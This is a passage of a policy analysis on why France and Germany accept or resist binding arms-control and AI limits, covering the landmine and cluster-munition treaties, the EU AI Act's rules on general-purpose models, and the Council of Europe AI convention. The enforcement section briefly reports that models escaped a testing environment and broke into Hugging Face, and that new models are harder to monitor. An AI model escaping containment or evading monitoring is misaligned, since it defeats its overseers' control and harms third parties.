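Landmines are a better test. The CCW works by consensus, and its talks had produced only modest limits on mines because the states that used them most would not agree to more. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the consensus rule in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. 122 countries did. The treaty allows no reservations, and members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

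France was slow to support the ban on anti-personnel mines. It had preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus, and in 1996 it still wanted to be able to use mines if its troops' safety required it. It gave up both positions in 1997. According to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale, France was then the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to ratify the treaty, in July 1998, and it finished destroying its stocks in December 1999, well ahead of schedule. It destroyed 1,098,485 mines in total, according to the treaty's records on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention website.

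France had little use for its million mines by the time it gave them up. Péria-Peigné (2025) explains in *Armes à sous-munitions et mines antipersonnel*, a paper for the French institute Ifri, that NATO had planned to scatter mines in the path of a Warsaw Pact invasion. But the pact had dissolved in 1991, and neither France nor Germany expected an army to cross its border. Both countries could also keep anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover.

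Finland had to give up much more under the same treaty. Its army had planned to use mines along the border with Russia, and it stayed out until 2012. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025), a brief from an Estonian think tank, lists the other countries on NATO's eastern edge that joined late: Lithuania in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005 and Poland after Finland. Finland's officers valued mines, so its decision to join doesn't fit well with the explanation that states accept limits when they give up little.

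Cluster munitions are rockets, shells or bombs that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some of these don't explode when they land but kill civilians years later. Norway led talks outside the CCW that produced a treaty in 2008. France and Germany joined it, but the United States, Russia and China again did not.

They also got an exception to the ban for munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The exception covers Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell and the French-Swedish Bonus, each of which releases two submunitions that search the ground for a vehicle and fire at it. These shells would probably count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. France and Germany therefore gave up their older cluster munitions but kept newer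 weapons that could do part of the same job.

The treaty still led its members to destroy 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, according to IRSEM (2025), a research institute of the French defence ministry. Germany alone destroyed about a third of the submunitions. Péria-Peigné notes that Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never joined, so most of Russia's EU neighbours kept this weapon even when relations with Moscow were much better.

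The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 restricts exports. Members must refuse a sale if they know the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or certain war crimes, and must assess the risk of other serious abuses. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. France and Germany ratified it a year later. The United States signed but never ratified, Russia did not join, and China joined only in 2020. The treaty added little to EU members' obligations, because EU law already required them to apply similar or stricter criteria.

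France and Germany refused to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in July 2017. France has its own nuclear weapons, and said together with Britain and the United States that it did not intend ever to join. Germany relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent and hosts American bombs. Austria, Ireland and Malta joined; all three are neutral, so they had no nuclear protection to give up.

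The French and German refusal to join the nuclear ban treaty fits two explanations, that European states accept limits when they give up little and that they wait for the major powers. Austria, Ireland and Malta joined although no nuclear-armed state did, which counts against the second. Belgium, which hosts American bombs as Germany does, also stayed out, yet in 2026 it asked for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, so its attitude to treaties evidently depends on the weapon.

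### Codes and declarations

In June 1998 the EU's governments adopted a Code of Conduct on Arms Exports. It listed eight criteria for judging a sale, such as the buyer's human rights record and the risk that the weapons would end up elsewhere. The code had no legal force until December 2008, when the governments turned it into a Common Position, a decision that binds all EU members. The change was delayed by several years, partly because France linked it to lifting the EU's arms embargo on China.

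By then ministries had been applying the criteria for a decade, so making them binding changed little. Each government still decides whether to license a sale, and no EU body can overrule it. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany stopped most arms exports to Saudi Arabia while France continued, although the same eight criteria bound both. The code shows that a non-binding European agreement can become law, at least when governments keep control over how to interpret it.

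The EU's code of conduct for outer space is better evidence of a European preference for non-binding agreements. A draft published in December 2008 asked countries to avoid creating debris and to notify one another of risky manoeuvres, but it had no legal force. Earlier that year, Russia and China had proposed a binding treaty against weapons in space. European governments and the United States objected that the treaty had no means of verification and did not cover ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which both Russia and China were developing.

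The code failed at a meeting in New York in July 2015, where Russia, China and several other states argued that such a text needed a UN mandate. Making the code voluntary did not win over Russia or China, though the EU may have hoped it would attract more of the major powers than a treaty. In 2022 France and Germany each made a voluntary promise not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which neither country had ever carried out.

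The clearest comparison is the 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. Ireland led the talks, which concerned ordinary bombs, shells and rockets. Campaigners wanted governments to stop using those with wide-area effects in towns. In *EWIPA*, a 2019 drafting paper, France, Germany and the United Kingdom wanted the declaration to say that existing humanitarian law provides "a sufficient framework" for protecting civilians, and to avoid implying that every use of explosive weapons in a town is illegal. They instead proposed practical measures, including a clear chain of command, strict rules of engagement, better training and exchanges of good practice.

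These measures closely resemble what France and Germany offered on autonomous weapons. But the same paper urges all states to ratify the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. France and Germany were therefore recommending binding bans on weapons they had already destroyed, while resisting any new restriction on the artillery and bombs they still used. How much military capability they stood to lose can explain this difference, which a general preference for non-binding measures can't.

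More than 80 states, including France, Germany, Britain and the United States, endorsed the declaration in Dublin in November 2022. They agreed to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas "as appropriate" when they expect harm to civilians. Russia and China did not take part. The final wording was slightly stricter than the 2019 paper's, but each army still decides what is appropriate.

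### The exits of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty was, according to the ICRC, the first time any state had denounced a global humanitarian treaty. The Lithuanian parliament approved the withdrawal on 18 July 2024, the government notified the UN on 6 September, and it took effect on 6 March 2025, according to the charity Humanity & Inclusion. Lithuania argued that it needed every means of deterring an aggressor because Russia uses these weapons. NV's *Vilnius exits cluster munitions treaty, citing Russian threat* (2025) reports that the country also promised to clear unexploded munitions as soon as possible after any fighting.

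Twelve days after that exit, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, they cited the increased military threat from Russia and Belarus and the need to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced on 1 April that it also intended to leave.

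The three Baltic states filed their notices on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The exits took effect six months later, on 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February for Poland. The treaty's president noted that no member had ever left before (Ichikawa, 2025, *Statement by the 22MSP President*). Before these exits, all EU countries had belonged to the treaty.

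Péria-Peigné gives the fullest account of the military reasoning. Until 2022 the Baltic states and Poland planned to give up ground if necessary and wait for NATO reinforcements. Then Russian troops tortured and killed civilians in the parts of Ukraine they occupied, and Ukraine's failed counter-offensive in 2023 showed how hard it is to retake lost land. The eastern governments decided to defend all their territory from the start. A minefield covered by artillery slows an attacker and forces its troops to bunch together, so a smaller army can hit them. Cluster munitions also appeal to smaller armies because one launcher firing them can do the work of a battery of six to eight launchers firing ordinary warheads.

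Doubts about US protection made this more urgent. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the ministers made their recommendation after the United States suggested its commitment to defend NATO allies might become conditional.

The treaty's rules on leaving may also have encouraged early exits. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, only countries not engaged in armed conflict may withdraw, so a government that thinks it may have to fight has a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, told the other members in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and they replied that the treaty does not permit suspension.

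Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines again, so the exits were more than symbolic. But all five governments stayed in the Arms Trade Treaty and the blinding laser protocol, and had not turned against arms treaties in general. They also stayed in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which is less strict than the treaty they left. It permits anti-personnel mines under conditions such as marking minefields and recording their locations.

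Finland (2025) told the members' meeting in December that it remained dedicated to the treaty's humanitarian principles. That commitment is now only political, and the law does not require Finland to keep it.

### How France and Germany responded

France and Germany kept their own obligations but did little in public to stop other states from leaving. In September 2024, they and the other members of the cluster munitions treaty approved a report in which they "deeply regretted" Lithuania's decision to withdraw and urged it to reconsider, according to *12 MSP to the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024) by ICBL-CMC, the coalition that campaigns against cluster munitions and landmines. A year later, when five states were leaving the landmine treaty, its members expressed only "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained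 that this was too weak.

Germany's own statement was gentler still. Germany (2025) told the December meeting that it remained "fully committed" to the treaty, condemned Russia's use of mines and presented the exits as a consequence of Russian aggression. It did not criticise the five governments or ask them to return. It stressed that it had spent more than €70 million on mine clearance and related work in 2024, making it the second-largest national donor. According to Terre des Hommes, German charities had already accused their government of keeping silent about its partners' decisions. Britain, also a member, said it hoped the withdrawals would be temporary.

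In April 2025, France's national human rights commission wrote to the government asking it to use every available means to discourage the exits (CNCDH, 2025). More than 70 public figures made a similar appeal in *Le Monde* that month, initiated by the charity Handicap International, which was still circulating it in March 2026. The EU also reaffirmed its common position in favour of the treaty in April 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), but five of its members left anyway.

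Some German politicians wanted to follow the eastern states. UNITED24 Media's *German Lawmaker Urges Temporary Exit From Anti-Mine Treaty Over Russian Threat* reports that Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democrat in the Bundestag, called in July 2025 for Germany to withdraw temporarily from the landmine treaty. The government did not take up the idea. Péria-Peigné thought it very unlikely that France or Germany would leave either of the two treaties.

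France has stayed in the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but for different reasons. It would have limited use for anti-personnel mines because it has no border with Russia. Cluster munitions would be more useful because the French army is very short of the firepower to saturate a wide area. Péria-Peigné counts about a hundred howitzers and fewer than ten rocket launchers. But leaving would make French diplomacy less coherent and weaken its commitment to arms control, so the government was not considering it.

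### Which explanations survive

| Case | Form | What Europeans gave up | Did the US, Russia and China join? | Verification | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | CCW protocol | A weapon few armies had bought | All three | None | No European exits |
| Landmines, 1997 | Separate treaty | Existing stocks; part of Finland's border defence | None | Annual reports; possible fact-finding missions | Five EU members left in 2025 and 2026 |
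| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Separate treaty | Older rockets, shells and bombs | None | Annual reports | Lithuania left in 2025 |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Treaty adopted by UN vote | Little beyond existing EU rules | China only | Annual reports | No European exits |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Treaty adopted by UN vote | Nothing that Austria, Ireland or Malta had | None | Nuclear safeguards inspections | France and Germany still outside |
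| EU arms exports, 1998 and 2008 | Code, then binding EU decision | Some freedom over licences | Not open to them | Reports and consultation | Governments apply it differently |
| Outer space code, 2008 to 2015 | Voluntary code, never adopted | Nothing | No; Russia and China objected | None | Voluntary promises on missile tests |
| Explosive weapons, 2022 | Declaration | Little beyond existing law | US only | None | Meetings to compare practice |

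France and Germany have no general preference for non-binding instruments. They joined four of the five treaties in the table, and the EU turned its own export code into law. The two countries did prefer voluntary texts on space and on explosive weapons, and that preference needs a separate explanation.

European states also do not insist that the major powers accept the same limits. France and Germany accepted complete bans on landmines and cluster munitions, although the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Russia's absence mattered later to the countries that expected to fight it. Lithuania justified leaving the cluster munitions treaty by pointing to Russian cluster munitions. Russia had never joined that treaty, but Lithuania had become more likely to face those weapons.

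The best explanation is that states accept binding limits when they give up little by doing so. This fits the treaties France and Germany joined, the exception they obtained for their modern shells and their refusal of the nuclear ban, and it fits the 2019 drafting paper especially well. It fits less well with Finland, which gave up mines that its army wanted, and with France's decision to stay in a cluster munitions treaty that now requires a greater sacrifice. The French case suggests that a binding commitment itself has some force, because leaving attracts attention and damages a government's reputation. A treaty that required little sacrifice at first can therefore still restrain a government years later, when the weapon has become useful again.

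Rising threats explain when countries left treaties and which ones did, mainly because the threats made particular weapons more valuable. Russia's neighbours stayed in the treaties on weapons they didn't want. Danger alone also wasn't enough to make countries leave. No European state left when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Norway, which borders Russia and belongs to NATO, stayed in both the landmine and cluster munitions treaties after 2022.

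Autonomous weapons fit this pattern only in part. If states accept limits when they give up little by doing so, it makes sense that France has resisted rules that would forbid the partially autonomous weapons it wants. But France should also readily make its narrow ban on fully autonomous weapons binding, whether or not the United States and Russia join, and it hasn't asked for this. One possible reason is that a protocol would also regulate the weapons France does want, and nobody knew in October 2026 how strictly. Another may be that no separate treaty on autonomous weapons is close to completion. On landmines, France also held to the consensus forum until other governments had almost finished a separate treaty.

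### How much eight cases can show

Eight cases are too few to distinguish between four explanations with any confidence, and the cases are not independent. The cluster munitions campaign copied the landmine campaign, often with the same diplomats and activists. Four of the five governments that withdrew from the landmine treaty announced their withdrawals together, so the five are better counted as one or two observations.

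The selection matters even more. Most of these cases are humanitarian bans from a period when Western Europe felt safe. Three older treaties give a different impression of how much the major powers matter:

- The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft that NATO and Warsaw Pact countries could keep, with inspections to check. Germany destroyed thousands of weapons under it, most of them inherited from East Germany. Russia suspended the treaty in 2007 and left in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it too.
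- The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) binds the United States, Russia and China. Its inspectors may visit civilian chemical plants, which Germany accepted despite having one of the world's largest chemical industries.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) has never entered into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. France ratified in 1998, but it had just finished its last series of tests.

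The test ban fits the explanation that states accept limits when they have little to give up. The other two cases suggest that France and Germany will also accept limits that require large sacrifices, including from their own industry, when their rivals accept the same limits and someone can check compliance. Few of the limits in the table required such sacrifices. The exceptions are the nuclear ban, which France and Germany refused, and the ban that required Finland to give up its mines. The table is therefore good evidence that European governments will accept limits without the major powers when they give up little by doing so, but it is a poor guide to whether they would accept more demanding ones.

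## Why did the EU write binding AI rules at home?

The EU's AI Act is the best evidence that Europe does not generally prefer voluntary commitments. It places legal duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed something much softer, codes of conduct with no penalties at first. They accepted binding duties only after a month of bargaining in which none of them had a veto.

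### The November 2023 paper

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it meant to regulate particular uses of AI. The law would ban a few, put strict conditions on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and mostly leave the rest alone. Then ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a model that people could use for almost anything didn't fit this scheme well. The European Parliament wanted rules for the models themselves, then usually called foundation models. Spain, negotiating for the member governments, proposed rules that were stricter for the most powerful models.

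France, Germany and Italy rejected this at a Council working group meeting on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ). Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* reports that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, was among those who left. He recalled thinking that the Act had at most a 10 per cent chance of passing, according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, from the privacy association IAPP.

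On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They accepted the need for "comprehensive regulation of AI systems" but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models, proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The mandatory part was a model card, in which the developer would describe a model's capabilities, limits and intended use, along with the results of studies on bias and security. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could consider a system of penalties.

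The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach" to foundation models, which would have placed extra duties on the most powerful ones. This proposal is unrelated to the two-tier approach to autonomous weapons that France and Germany had supported a year earlier.

The paper otherwise closely resembles their 2017 proposal on weapons, which included a code of conduct, transparency measures and an expert committee. But it would have made model cards compulsory, and the three governments at least allowed for penalties later, while they had offered nothing comparable in Geneva.

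### Why they wanted self-regulation

The main argument in the joint paper was that AI's risks come from how people use it, not from the technology itself. A bank that uses a model to judge loan applications can harm people in ways the model's developer never intended, so it makes some sense to regulate the bank. The argument is weaker for dangers that come from the model. If a model can help someone write malicious software, every business that builds on it has the same problem, and the developer is in the best position to find and fix it.

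Competition was the other big reason. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that to "play in the top AI league worldwide" Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology, according to a Reuters report in the Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). IAPP reported that France and Germany argued the proposed rules would hurt European developers such as the French start-up Mistral. Germany had its own developer to protect, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Tech Policy Press attributed the French, German and Italian governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies.

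Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the German economy ministry, gave a more cautious reason. She told Reuters that the technical and legal terrain had "not yet been defined". France and Germany had made a similar argument in 2017, when they called a ban on autonomous weapons premature.

This fits the pattern in the arms treaties, where European governments accepted binding rules that required them to give up little. France and Germany were content with binding law for most of the Act and resisted it where they hoped to build national champions. Their position on the Act doesn't show whether Germany was following France or protecting its own industry, because in 2023 both motives would again have led to the same policy.

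### The compromise

Parliament wanted the duties in the law itself. Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, said on 15 November that leaving the duties to a future AI body and secondary legislation might break the deadlock, but that "delegating is not the desired scenario" (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

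The final round of talks began on 6 December and ended in a deal late on 8 December. Parliament got binding duties and two classes of model. The three governments kept a code as the main practical guide to compliance, and developers got time before any penalties.

| Issue | The three governments' paper | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duties | Codes of conduct | The law, with a code of practice as one way to comply |
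| Extra duties for the most powerful models | No | Yes |
| Documentation | Model cards | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content |
| Penalties | None at first, possibly some later | Fines from August 2026, a year after the duties began |
| Oversight | A body that could check model cards | An AI Office that can demand information, test models and order changes |

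The year without fines resembles the observation period that the three governments had requested, except that they wanted to decide afterwards whether to have penalties at all, while the Act set the date for fines in advance. Parliament won on the main question of whether the law itself should bind the developers of these models.

### What developers of the most capable models must do

All providers of general-purpose models must document them and give certain information to the authorities and to businesses that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

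A common way to estimate this number is to multiply a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if it considers that model just as capable.

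Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, which includes attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

The risks include cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and people losing control of a model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

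These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed by August 2025, as had Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the companies France and Germany had worried about. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

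On the scale of five kinds of limit, the documentation and incident reports belong to the first kind, and the testing and risk reduction to the second. The Act also sets limits of the third kind by banning uses such as manipulative systems and unfair social scoring. But no provision forbids a general-purpose model from having a particular capability.

Nothing in the Act belongs to the fourth or fifth kind. A developer may exceed the compute threshold by any amount if it takes on the extra duties. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but it doesn't need permission to train or release the model. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Such an order would hurt the provider's business, but the provider could still train its next model and sell the old one elsewhere.

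By the measures used earlier for the weapons proposals, the Act scores high on obligation and delegation. The AI Office can investigate, and companies can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice, whereas the French and German papers on weapons would have given no outside body a similar role. The Act's depth is harder to judge. It partly turned existing practice into law, because most leading developers were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities, but it would require more of a company that wanted to cut testing to release a model sooner.

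### Armies and security services are exempt

The Act does not cover AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers justified the exclusion partly on the grounds that member states are responsible for their own national security. They added that public international law was the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. In practice, that leaves autonomous weapons to talks such as the CCW's.

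The Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded purely military systems. In their common position of December 2022, the member governments widened the exclusion to cover defence and national security. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists who obtained records of ambassadors' meetings, reported in January 2025 that France had been especially insistent on the exclusion.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion somewhat. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to the public and to an army still has to meet the duties for that model, but the AI Office doesn't supervise how the army uses it.

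This weakens the Act as a counterexample. France and Germany accepted binding rules for companies, most of them American, but made sure the rules would not apply to their own armed forces. Their reluctance to accept limits on autonomous weapons concerned those forces, so the two positions are compatible. The Act is still more relevant than any weapons treaty to predicting what they will accept on frontier AI, because it regulates the same models and companies.

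### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its AI Office can now request documents, get access to models for testing and require companies to reduce risks. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

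The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. It asked how many had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

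One of the incidents exposed a gap in the law. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear what the AI Office could do about the breach (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarising the New York Times). Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, in the Chinese outlet Yicai). The exemption is a serious weakness in a law meant to address loss of control, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

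The Office is also small. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission announced 38 additional staff in July, and Uuk puts the Office's AI safety unit at about 40 people. In November three campaign groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also urged the Commission to use evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal, as well as requests for information.

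### What the digital omnibus changed

France and Germany had meanwhile been trying to loosen other parts of the Act. In October 2025 the German government sent Brussels ten pages of requests, which Heise describes in *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. Germany wanted to delay the rules for high-risk systems by a year, drop the requirement to assess their effects on human rights, and widen the exemptions for research and smaller companies.

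It also wanted the EU to identify models with systemic risk by more than computing power. That could loosen the rules by exempting a large but harmless model, or tighten them by covering a small one whose developer had found a way to make it dangerous with less computing power.

France publicly backed the delay to the AI Act at a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) quotes the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, who said the Act brought too many uncertainties while the United States and China led the race. "We simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate," she said. Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, preferred to build products first and then examine their safety closely, which he called "learn-by-mistakes". Sweden and Czechia had also argued for a delay months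 earlier, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*.

These requests are hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, in which France and Germany said that the EU should regulate applications and leave the underlying models to codes of conduct. Two years later they wanted to postpone the rules on applications. The Commission had a practical reason for delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. But concern for domestic industry explains both positions better than the principle of regulating applications does.

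The Commission proposed its amendments the day after the Berlin summit, as part of a package called the digital omnibus. They became Regulation 2026/1744, which Cuatrecasas summarises in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, a longer delay than the year France and Germany had requested. The high-risk rules for AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The omnibus also added a ban on systems that create child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of identifiable people, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

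Germany wanted more, and in April 2026 its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised business leaders that he would try to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket". The other governments did not support him. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reports that the Council rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI that month, although this put it in conflict with Parliament. The deal of 7 May gave Germany part of what it wanted by moving machinery largely out of the Act and into separate product-safety law, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Parliament had been the stricter side on foundation models in 2023, but in 2026 it was more willing than the Council to make concessions to industry.

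The omnibus kept the August 2026 start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, as ComplexDiscovery noted. The rules that France and Germany had opposed most strongly in 2023 therefore took effect on time, while the rules on applications were delayed.

### What majority voting changed

The EU adopted the Act mainly as a law for its single market, under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that the omnibus has the same legal basis. Under Article 114, the Commission proposes a law, and Parliament and the Council must both approve it. The Council normally needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four or more governments representing more than 35 per cent of the population can block a law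 by withholding their support.

France, Germany and Italy could not block the law by themselves, but they have nearly half of the EU's population between them and needed only one more government to do so. That gave them enough weight to win concessions. The ambassadors of all 27 governments endorsed the final text in February 2024, so nobody formally outvoted the three. They compromised, at least partly because holding out might not have worked.

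They also had reasons to want a deal. The rules on foundation models were one part of a much larger law that all three supported, and with European elections due in June 2024, failure to agree in December could have delayed that law for a long time. The heaviest duties would also fall mainly on American companies at first.

In the CCW, either France or Germany could block a treaty alone, and no parliament has to approve the text before governments adopt it. The AI Act shows that when a majority might impose binding rules and the rest of the package is attractive, both governments will accept rules they had argued against. It is much weaker evidence that they would volunteer for such rules where each had a veto.

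## What has Europe accepted internationally on AI?

European governments have accepted one binding AI treaty. It had not entered into force by late October 2026, and the EU intends to carry it out through its existing AI Act. The other international texts they have signed are voluntary and mostly contain promises of transparency, testing and sharing information about incidents. These fall under the two lightest of the five kinds of limit described earlier. None of the voluntary texts caps the size of a model or sets out when its developer would have to stop.

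### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and takes a risk-based approach (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Countries outside Europe may join.

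The convention obliges its members to adopt or maintain measures that:

- make AI systems transparent enough to oversee, including by identifying content that AI has generated
- hold somebody accountable when a system violates human rights
- protect equality and privacy
- let people challenge decisions that significantly affect their rights, and tell them when they are dealing with a machine
- identify, reduce and monitor risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

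The convention also requires members to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but it bans nothing itself. It therefore belongs with the first two kinds of limit and only points towards the third.

How far these duties apply depends on who uses the system. If a police force uses facial recognition to find a suspect, the convention applies in full, even if a contractor runs the software. If an intelligence service uses the same software to protect national security, its government need not apply the convention, although the service must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention entirely excludes national defence, including an army's targeting software.

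Each member chooses whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" for them. This was a compromise between American negotiators, who wanted the duties to cover only public bodies by default, and the European Commission, which argued for including companies. Norway chose to apply the obligations to private firms, and Ukraine chose other measures.

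The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier developer could therefore train a very capable model and keep it in-house, largely outside the convention's reach.

Twenty countries and the EU had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Fifteen of the countries are members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

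The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards those three.

No EU country, including France and Germany, is on the list. The EU joined on behalf of all 27, and under EU law its agreements bind its members, so their absence doesn't show refusal or indifference. But there is no record of a separate French or German decision about the treaty, only of whatever the two governments said and did inside the EU.

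The EU gave up very little by ratifying the convention. It formally declared that it would apply the convention's duties to private companies "through the implementation of" the AI Act. The EU chose the more demanding of the two options for companies, but it had already passed the law that would satisfy that option. The approaching ratification evidently didn't stop EU negotiators from agreeing, eight days beforehand, to delay some of that law's main provisions.

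Ratifying the convention could still matter if the EU later wanted to abandon its AI rules. Once the convention was in force, the EU would have to replace those rules with others that met the convention's obligations, or withdraw from it. But the obligations are general enough for a much weaker law to meet them, and the convention creates no court to decide whether a law does. Members report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss the reports and make recommendations.

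### Seoul, and a change of subject in Paris

The AI safety summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. France, Germany, the EU, the United States and China were among those who agreed there that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the summits' aims as strengthening the science of frontier risk, having companies present and improve their safety frameworks, and building cooperation on cross-border risks.

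The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to discussing limits. In a ministerial statement that France, Germany and the EU joined, governments recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models. They undertook to help identify thresholds of risk, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They hoped to discuss proposals for these thresholds by the next summit, in France.

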